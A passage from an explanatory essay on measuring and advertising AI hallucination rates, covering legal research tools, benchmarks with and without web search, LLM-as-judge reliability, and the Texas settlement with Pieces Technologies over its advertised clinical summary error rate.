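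Magesh and colleagues accept that the tool links to real documents but argue that this makes the claim true only in the narrowest sense. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations, which they call "a plainly irrational result".

In a real example that comes close, they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, with a citation and a date. The case exists, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the answer's summary suggested that a third judge, Ellis, wrote it. The case wasn't notable either, since only one later opinion outside the same litigation had cited it. The search had probably matched "Judge Luther" with a plaintiff named William Luther. The citation would pass LexisNexis's test, even though almost all of the answer's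 description of the case was wrong.

LexisNexis's sentence was about citations, so the *Brown* argument doesn't show that it was false, only that it is little evidence of whether the answers are right. In the filtering formula, a working citation check has a false-pass rate near zero for invented cases and near 100% for real cases that don't support the claim. The check is still useful, and it would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement for a research assistant could easily think it covers the answers too.

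The narrow claim is also in some doubt. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025, though they do not say whether those citations had links.

Errors involving real cases can be harder to detect than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case and compare it with the claim. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that discussed *Casey* and was still good law. LexisNexis's citation service marked that case with a positive symbol, so a quick check would have made the answer look more reliable than it was.

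Thomson Reuters was less consistent about what it meant by "hallucination". One executive defined hallucinations in a press release as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, told the legal technology site LawNext that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", then explained that made-up case names and statutes were no longer common. The 33% total combines invented law with misread and misapplied law, so it refutes the broader impression that "nearly zero" gives, but not Dahn's statement if Dahn meant only invented law.

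Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a stricter test than either side used in 2024. For each statement that might affect what a user does, they ask whether its source exists, supports the statement, applies to the user's situation, is current, and has the authority the answer claims for it. In their example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A "yes" could cite a real rule that says 30 days, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

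That answer would pass both a citation check and a check that the cited rule says "30 days", because the error is in applying the rule to this user. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their method on 18 short answers they had written themselves, so they have shown how to label such errors but not how often real products make them. They also point out that a blanket refusal withholds information the user is entitled to, so they would not give a tool full credit for abstaining.

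LexisNexis has since changed some of its wording. Magesh and colleagues quote it as saying that "unlike other vendors" it delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In its reply to the study, LexisNexis uses nearly the same sentence but promises "100% authority-backed linked legal citations". It still uses "hallucination-free" elsewhere in the reply, and it also concedes that no generative AI tool can be completely accurate. "Authority-backed" isn't clearly more modest, because a reader could take it to mean that the authority supports the statement, and a link can't establish that.

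### The companies' objections

Thomson Reuters had a good objection to the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. The company said that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes and would "understandably not perform well" at it. Dahn's "nearly zero" had also referred to AI-Assisted Research. Greg Lambert, a law-firm technology specialist, asked Westlaw's tool a question from one of the published failures, why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, and it correctly replied that she had not.

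The researchers had wanted to test that product, but Daniel Ho, one of them, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company granted access after the study's first version appeared, and the researchers added the results within weeks. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw product gave about twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law but also hallucinated about twice as often.

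Both companies said their internal tests showed lower rates. That may well be true, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their figures do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. A company that tested typical customer questions, or counted only invented cases, could honestly get a much lower number. But neither company released its data with its reply, so outsiders could not tell whether the difference came from easier questions, a narrower definition or better performance.

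LexisNexis also said that a new version, released in late April 2024 just after the test, addressed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues agree that their results don't apply to it. Both companies have since changed their products again. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released its assistant Protégé in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. The 17% and 33% are therefore useful for judging the advertising of 2024, but not as error rates for today's products.

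### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer independent tests measure different things. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of three specialised legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US law questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) defines an accurate response as substantively correct "with no incorrect elements". According to a summary on the website Xira, the tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage scored between 79% and 81%, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the lawyers scored 71%.

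About one response in five therefore fell short, but that isn't a hallucination rate, because the legal tools sometimes produced no response. The specialised tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) puts all four AI products within four points of each other on overall score, which also includes other criteria.

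Vals AI's legal research results do not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after taking the test, the published scores may be better than those of the whole market.

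*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did test both market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, but on a narrower task. Each has a feature that surveys the law of all 50 states. The researchers gave these features 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Westlaw answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

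Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but about half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI was wrong in 31% of its "yes" answers, but it found only 29% of the laws. Westlaw reported a law that wasn't in the key on 36% of all questions, and Lexis+ AI did so on 6%. If only invented laws count as hallucinations, Lexis+ AI's rate is one-sixth of Westlaw's, but the two rates are nearly equal if silently omitting a state from a survey also counts.

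These scores need some caution because the answer key, a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, had gaps. Afane and colleagues checked 181 laws that their own research tool, STARA, seemed to have made up, and found that 135 were real laws the department had missed. This raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' results, which would have taken far more work. In a sample, 5 of the 47 laws that Westlaw seemed to have made up were real, as were 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI. A full correction would probably raise Westlaw's score only a little, and it could lower Lexis+ AI's because some omissions now counted as correct would become misses.

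The way the products accept questions added to the difficulty. Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background that explained each one. Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. When they switched from all 50 states to three at a time, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

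In systems built by researchers, changing the search program changed the error rates even when the language model stayed the same. When Das and colleagues replaced GPT-5's keyword search, described earlier, with a search by meaning, the share of answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20.1% to 36.2%, but the share with a contradicted claim fell from 10.7% to 5.3%. Across their eight systems and two bodies of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained an unsupported claim.

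*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, a general-purpose RAG tool, a small set of relevant briefs and put 100 queries to it. They found problems in 66% of the outputs. This is not a hallucination rate, because the problems included answers that missed the legal context as well as hallucinated citations and wrong references to sources.

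None of these tests gives a current hallucination rate for the main research assistants of LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, but they make it hard to believe that legal databases have eliminated false answers. The later evidence fits the view that invented cases have become a smaller part of the problem for tools with a legal database, but that these tools still often misread or misapply the law.

*U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, follows the same pattern. A federal appeals court criticised a lawyer whose staff had used CoCounsel to prepare briefs. According to LLRX, the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The judges used the word "hallucinations" only for fictitious cases, as LexisNexis does, but held that the lawyer had still failed in the duty to check the work. One case can't show how often such errors occur, or how much of the fault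 lay with the software.

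## Chatbots tested with and without web search

Outsiders can only approximate how much a legal database helps, because the companies don't sell the same product without one. General chatbots allow a more direct comparison, because a tester can often switch web search off, ask the same questions again and see how much the hallucination rate changes.

OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking, a model it released in August 2025, with and without web browsing. On FActScore, which asks for biographies, the model's hallucination rate was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. On LongFact, two sets of questions that call for long answers, browsing lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.7% on one set and from 1.4% to 0.8% on the other. The rates with browsing measure the language model together with a search engine, rather than the model answering from memory.

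### Why Artificial Analysis tests from memory

AA-Omniscience is closed-book, so it tests models only without web search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's own knowledge still matters when it can search. A model that knows a subject needs fewer searches, which take time and money, and it also searches better. For example, it has to recognise an acronym before it can look for the right thing. A model that misjudges what it knows will search when it doesn't need to and answer from memory when it should search.

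The test's rates come from models that were told to answer only if they were confident, which encourages them to abstain. The questions are also deliberately hard. Jackson and colleagues filtered them by trying them on leading models, and the October 2026 edition dropped those that had become too easy. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot makes mistakes in everyday use.

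The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. The test's formula divides that by the 21% it did not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 shared the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, was third at 8%. A small model can rank this high because declining to answer lowers the rate.

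A low hallucination rate is useful in a product that can search, because the software can treat "I don't know" as a signal to look something up. Jackson and colleagues made this point about Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right when the test first appeared, compared with 39% for GPT-5. But Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. With a search engine attached, Haiku would have had far fewer wrong answers to act on before it searched.

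Even a closed-book test may not isolate the trained network. Artificial Analysis lists its top entry as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", which apparently means that another model answers when Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable from replying. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about the earlier Fable 5 in the newsletter The Batch, explains why testers have no good way to avoid this. If they bypass the safeguards, they score a version the public can't use, but if they leave them on, Anthropic can change the score by adjusting them.

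Artificial Analysis accepts the use of tools in general. Its GDPval-AA test of office work lets models browse the web. Its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. Artificial Analysis measures memory and finished work separately, which seems right.

### Why other tests allow browsing

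The main argument for allowing search is that people use chatbots with search. But search makes many older tests nearly useless. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% correctly. SimpleQA has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so faults in the test could account for much of the remaining 4.9%. With search allowed, SimpleQA is a poor test of what a model knows and too easy to be a good test of how well it searches.

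The *HalluHard* researchers therefore wanted a test that stayed difficult with search switched on. They wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction for the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims.

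Outside programming, the hallucination rate is the share of verifiable claims whose cited source can't be found or doesn't support what the model wrote. For example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but that paper says the answers should not change over time. For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument.

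To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per response. The published rates therefore come from 500 conversations, not 950. These are the results for the two models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
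|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%. That is a larger drop than the 13 points between GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2, both without search. Both models in the table are now about a year old and well behind the strongest models, so the effect of search is more informative than the rates.

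Without search, Opus 4.5 had to recall a source as well as a fact, and a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the 60% doesn't mean that 60% of what it wrote from memory was false. Some of the benefit of search is that the model can copy a reference instead of remembering one. A test that didn't require citations would probably show a smaller difference.

The choice of questions can affect the hallucination rate more than search does. Without search, GPT-5-thinking's rate was 64.8% on *HalluHard* and between 1.1% and 3.7% on the three tests in OpenAI's chart. An advertisement could quote the lower figures accurately and still mislead a doctor who planned to ask for citations to medical guidelines.

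### Missing sources and sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* reports the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. Subtracting the claims with a missing source from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Share of claims, research questions | Source missing | Source real but doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
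| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the missing sources for both models, which accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement. The share of its claims with a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. But because more of its claims now had a real source, the chance that a real source failed to support its claim fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that chance fell from 74% to 24%.

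The researchers give two likely reasons for the hallucinations that remained with web search. First, many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model might guess the details from a title and summary. Second, Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Opus 4.5 may therefore owe part of its lower rate to citing sources that are easier to read. A user who wanted the original research might have preferred GPT's sources, though perhaps not how GPT used them.

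Legal research tools show the same pattern. Invented cases became rarer, but misread cases, which are harder to spot, remained.

### When search makes the rate worse

The hallucination rate rose with search in two cells of the results table, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming.

Both increases could be due to chance. Differences of this size would not be statistically significant even if every claim and every response were independent, and claims from the same conversation are not independent. On the law questions, changing how long GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering had a larger effect than search did. Its rate was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

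Search could also make answers worse in some cases. A model that would have stated a general legal rule correctly may instead follow a search result about a different jurisdiction. Search results can also lead a model to add details, any of which may be wrong. *HalluHard* found a similar pattern with reasoning, as models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims and sources. Errors also carry over within a conversation, because a model's earlier replies become part of its prompt. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later.

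Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on programming, while Opus 4.5's rose slightly. The two companies' search tools differ as well as their models, and each ran with its default settings, so the test can't show whether the model or the search tool caused the difference.

### A language model as judge

Language models, not people, graded most of these answers. The judge in *HalluHard* is GPT-5-mini with its own search tools. It picks out a claim, searches for the cited source in up to five rounds and downloads the full text where it can. It then selects the most relevant passages and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If the result is inconclusive, another language model with web search takes over.

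To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their joint verdict on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. The judge is about as reliable as a person at checking that a source exists and somewhat less reliable at checking that it supports the claim. On the second task, it did better than SAFE, an older automated judge that uses only the snippets in search results and matched the students' verdict 81.8% of the time.

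The judge and the students disagreed about whether roughly 15 claims were supported, which is too few to give a precise error rate. None of those claims came from law or medicine. Opus 4.5 with search had a measured hallucination rate of 29.6% on the research questions. If the judge's error rate on research questions in general is about 12%, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 17.5% (if all the mistakes were false alarms) to nearly 42% (if all were missed hallucinations).

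If the judge was equally likely to be wrong about good and bad claims, the true hallucination rate would be about 23% with search and 95% without it, compared with the published 29.6% and 84.0%. Such errors push every rate towards 50%, so they understate the benefit of search. Errors would exaggerate the benefit most if the judge raised false alarms only when search was off and missed hallucinations only when it was on, but even then a difference of about 30 points would remain. The judge's errors therefore can't explain the benefit of search on research questions, though they are large enough to produce the small increase on law.

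The researchers left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links it returned. The judge also counts a reference as invented if it can't find the source, which is unfair to a model that cites real sources that are hard to find online.

Grading is easier in AA-Omniscience because each question has a short reference answer, so the grading model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, doesn't have to find or interpret a source. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The grading model should mark 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. But a test with short answers doesn't measure how accurate a model is in long ones, where it selects which facts to state.

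A developer could also use a judge like *HalluHard*'s as a checker between the language model and the user, where it would catch many unsupported claims. But if the developer then used the same judge to measure the product, the reported hallucination rate would be close to zero, because the judge would already have blocked nearly everything it could recognise as wrong. The hallucinations it missed would reach the user and go uncounted. A fair measurement needs a different judge, preferably a person with access to the sources.

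### When search finds the wrong page

*HalluHard* defines hallucination as a lack of support and separates it from retrieval errors, in which the search returns an irrelevant document. The researchers argue that retrieval depends on a different ability and should be tested separately. They treat outdated training data and mistakes in reasoning the same way. The study of legal research tools instead graded search and writing together.

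The hallucination rate published in *HalluHard* can be higher or lower than the share of statements that are false, because its definition depends on whether the cited source exists and supports the statement. Suppose a user asks for a grant application deadline, the search returns last year's page, and the chatbot copies the old date with a link. The page supports the date, so this doesn't count as a hallucination, but the user misses the deadline. If the chatbot instead gives the right date but links to a page that doesn't mention it, that counts as a hallucination even though the user has the correct information.

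Retrieval errors are common enough to matter. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, researchers tested six models with web search, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on daily questions in six languages, based on BBC News reports. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about the study, divides the models' task into three steps: understanding the question, finding a document that contains the answer, and extracting the answer from it. A wrong name in the question makes the answer hard to find, a document without the necessary facts makes an error more likely, and a model with little training in the document's language may not be able to use it. A groundedness test is designed to catch failures at the third step, but it can miss failures at the first two if the model faithfully reports the wrong document.

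A researcher who wants to improve a language model can reasonably leave retrieval errors out of its hallucination rate, because retraining the model won't fix a bad search engine. A company that advertises a chatbot's low hallucination rate should include them, because if it counts the benefit of the errors that search prevents, it should also count the errors that search introduces.

One compromise is to test memory and search separately and report both results. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and programmers, describes a Google benchmark that does this. Its search test uses the same search engine, Brave, for every model. This makes the models easier to compare but the results less like those of real products, since companies choose their own search tools. Hacks/Hackers adds that Google's own model leads the benchmark,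 which is a reason for some scepticism, though the researchers documented their methods and kept some of the questions private.

### Products that don't always search

A test with search always on or always off doesn't cover the common case in which the chatbot decides when to search. In that case, its error rate depends on which questions it looks up.

Take an invented model that gets 30 of 100 questions wrong from memory and 10% wrong whenever it searches. Suppose it looks up 40 of them:

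| Questions the model looks up | Wrong from memory | Wrong after searching | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 at random | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| The 30 it would get wrong, and 10 others | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 it would have got right | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| All 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the same memory, search engine and number of searches, the total ranges from 4 to 34. A model that searches only when the answer isn't in its memory does better than one that searches every time, because it avoids the errors that search would have introduced. One that searches only for answers already in its memory does worse than a model with no search. This is the best argument for Jackson and colleagues' closed-book test, even for people who only use chatbots with search, because a model's ability to detect when it lacks an answer affects how much the search engine helps.

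Models seem to recognise some gaps in their knowledge better than others. In a separate experiment, *HalluHard* asked models 350 short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones. The paper suggests that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones don't appear at all. Obscure facts are also where a search would help most, so a chatbot that searches only when a topic seems unfamiliar may skip the search when it needs it.

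Reasoning seems to help some models with this. GPT-5.2 declined far more questions when it reasoned first, particularly about obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. A developer can't assume that a model will search at better times if it reasons more.

A user may not notice whether a chatbot searched the web, and an evaluator who runs the same model through a programming interface with search always on measures it under different conditions. A chatbot's published hallucination rate therefore needs to come from the product as people use it, with a record of how often it searched. It also needs repeated trials. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a public, auditable test of leading models that the charity is building. The project's first report is titled *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. If a chatbot's answers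 change like that, a tester who asks each question once may record the right answer and miss the wrong one.

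## A hospital summary tool and what the law asks of an advertised rate

An advertised hallucination rate can also bring a company into conflict with consumer law. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, but Pieces insisted it was right.

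### From one in a thousand to one in 100,000

The software writes a summary of about 100 words from a patient's electronic record, according to Hospital Management. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The announcement gave the hallucination rate as "<.001" in its opening lines and the "severe hallucination rate" as less than 0.1% in its text. The two figures are equal, since .001 is 0.1%.

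Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* gave the severe hallucination rate as "under 0.001%", or fewer than 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than the earlier figure. Neither text explains the change. The software may have improved that much in a few months, Pieces may have narrowed its definition of "severe", or someone may have added a percent sign to ".001".

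Pieces' chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in the August announcement that the company was on track for less than 1 error in 1 million summaries. Rates this low are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some limit, a tester who finds no errors at all must have checked about three times as many summaries as the limit allows per error:

| Claimed limit | Faulty summaries per million, at most | Error-free summaries needed | Reading time at five minutes each |
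|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

Five minutes may be optimistic. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the hallucinations in one AI-written summary. At that speed, supporting the 0.001% claim would take 460,000 hours, though the study's summaries may have been longer, and looking only for severe errors should be quicker.

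The rate is also per summary, and the average patient had about 14 summaries. At the 0.1% limit, 1,000 of the first million summaries could have contained a severe error. If each of those 1,000 belonged to a different patient, 1.4% of patients would have had one.

Pieces compared its rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. But a medical record collects many notes over time, so it has more chances to contain an error than a 100-word summary does. The software also works from those records, so if it copies a wrong diagnosis, the summary is false even though it is grounded in the record.

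### The settlement

The Texas Attorney General's office (2024) says in its announcement that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. It alleges that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. The office gives no rate of its own in the announcement and does not explain how investigators reached this conclusion. It also uses "error rate" and "severe hallucination rate" interchangeably, although a summary can contain an error that isn't severe.

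The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company promises to follow certain rules without admitting that it broke the law. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it covers two measures, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are numerically identical, so a reader would need the definitions to know how the measures differ.

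In the agreement, Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate, which was the sole focus" of the agreement, and it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the terms. In its defence, it also said that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that it had been developing one.

Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that under the agreement, Pieces must define any metric it uses in its advertising and disclose how it calculated the number. It must also tell customers how to use its products and how they could cause harm. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid none. Breaking the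 agreement would count as initial evidence that Pieces violated the consumer-protection law. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one.

No court ruled on the rate, so the case does not establish that it was false. The duty to disclose the definition and the method is more useful to a buyer than the allegation, because the rate can depend heavily on what counts as "severe". If 1% of summaries contain an unsupported statement and one in a thousand of those statements is severe, the company could truthfully advertise either 1% or 0.001%.

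There are good reasons to grade errors by severity. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an ordinary hallucination rate gives a made-up citation the same weight as a made-up treatment protocol, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. Abridge, another company that sells medical documentation software, publishes a definition that a hospital could apply itself. An unsupported claim is "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely harm a patient's care. But a buyer who sees a low rate of severe errors also needs the total rate, to tell whether the software makes few errors or the company calls few of them severe.

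### The stage at which Pieces measured

In its 2023 announcement, Pieces attributed its low rate to "collaborative and adversarial AI", automated prompts, contextual modelling and human supervision. A year later, Pieces Technologies (2024) described its checking platform, SafeRead, as adversarial AI working alongside board-certified clinicians. "Adversarial AI" presumably means a second model that looks for errors in the first model's text. If so, the checked system consists of a language model, a checking model and clinicians.

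The company could have measured the rate at any of three stages: in the language model's drafts, after SafeRead had checked them, or after hospital staff had corrected what they received. The 2023 announcement suggests the second, because Pieces says that it uses human supervision "to achieve" the rate and that it guarantees the rate by contract through SafeRead. But neither that announcement nor the 2024 one states the stage outright, and a company case study, Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024), gives no hallucination rate.

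They also don't make clear whether the clinicians read every summary. Pieces called the summaries "autonomously written" and said they were produced "in real-time", which suggests that nobody approved them first. But a full review would have been possible. The first million summaries took about seven months, or roughly 4,700 a day. Ten clinicians working eight-hour days could have read them all at one minute each. At five minutes each, Pieces would have needed about fifty clinicians.

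### Reading every summary or a sample

The difference between full review and sampling is large. In an invented example, a product writes 100,000 summaries, 2,000 of them with a serious error, and clinicians notice and correct 80% of the errors in the summaries they read. Coverage stays at 100% because they correct summaries instead of blocking them.

| Summaries the clinicians read | Number read | Errors corrected | Released error rate |
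|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.00% |
| A random tenth | 10,000 | 160 | 1.84% |
| A tenth flagged by a second model, with 1,500 of the errors | 10,000 | 1,200 | 0.80% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,600 | 0.40% |

Reading a random tenth of the summaries hardly protects patients, because the other nine-tenths reach the hospital unread, but it is useful for measuring the error rate. The clinicians find 160 errors in 10,000 summaries, so they estimate a draft error rate of 1.6%. The true rate is 2%, because they miss a fifth of the errors.

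A company can misuse that sample without lying outright. After the corrections, only 40 of the 10,000 summaries still contain an error, a rate of 0.4%. The clinicians don't know about those 40, so their records would show a rate of zero. Either rate would describe only the reviewed tenth and would be poor evidence about the other nine-tenths, which nobody corrected.

People use their time much better when the second model chooses which summaries they read. But those summaries are useless for estimating the overall rate, since flagged summaries contain far more errors than the rest. A company that reviews this way needs a large, separate random sample to measure its product. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) describes choosing an adequate sample size as a key unsolved problem in medical imaging, because physicians cannot review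 unlimited cases.

The 80% in the example also matters. In the study reported by Clinical Trials Arena, an automated detector called Hypercube tended to overcount hallucinations but also found some that the human experts had missed. Human reviewers have a false-pass rate like any other checker, and a vendor that relies on them should measure it, for example by planting known errors in the summaries they read.

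### The hospital's own doctors

Doctors and nurses at the hospital may also correct a summary before anyone acts on it. In Pieces' 2023 announcement, Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer of a Houston hospital that used the software, cited "the low percentage of edits" by clinicians as a sign of its quality.

Few edits can also mean that people aren't checking closely. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested AI-written summaries on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of text written by physicians. Yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more errors in those that began as AI drafts. The lead author, William Small, warned that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. This tendency to trust polished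 output, known as automation bias, makes a hospital's edit rate poor evidence of a vendor's error rate.

A trial at Stanford produced several different figures for one product. Eleven hospital doctors received AI-drafted summaries for 384 discharges and could use, edit or ignore them. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the doctors used some of the AI's text in 57% of their final notes. This was more than the researchers had expected, according to Stanford University (2026). The doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. The health-technology writer Hughes reports that hallucinations appeared in 2% of these and omissions in 25%.

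Two cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The figure also depends on what doctors noticed, so automation bias could have lowered it. It describes only the drafts, and the rate in patients' final notes would depend on which drafts the doctors used and what they changed. The omissions are a separate concern, because a summary that leaves out a drug allergy can harm a patient without containing a false statement that would add to the hallucination rate.

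Abridge, whose software writes notes from doctor-patient conversations, is clearer about the order of events: its checker corrects the draft before the clinician sees it. HIT Consultant reports that the checker caught 97% of unsupported statements on the company's own test set of more than 10,000 encounters, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Abridge still describes clinician review as essential, but the 97% doesn't depend on it. A hospital can therefore see what the software does before hospital staff review the notes, although it would also need the error rate of the drafts to calculate how many errors will reach them.

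Reviewers who work for the vendor and read every summary before release should count as part of the checked system, because the hospital is buying their work along with the software. If they read only a sample, the vendor should count their corrections but report a rate for all summaries. The hospital's own doctors should not count as part of the system, because the vendor doesn't pay them and can't control how carefully they read. Pieces also advertised savings of 30 minutes to 2 hours per user per shift, and a hospital may lose much of that time if its staff have to compare every summary with the record.

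One could object that no summary is meant for use without a doctor, so a rate measured without a doctor's review describes a situation that never arises. This is a reason to publish a second rate for the final notes, measured at a named hospital, but it doesn't justify counting the hospital's work in the vendor's rate.

### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a distinction close to the one between a language model and a checked system. Article 3 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that models are essential components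 of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further parts, such as a user interface.

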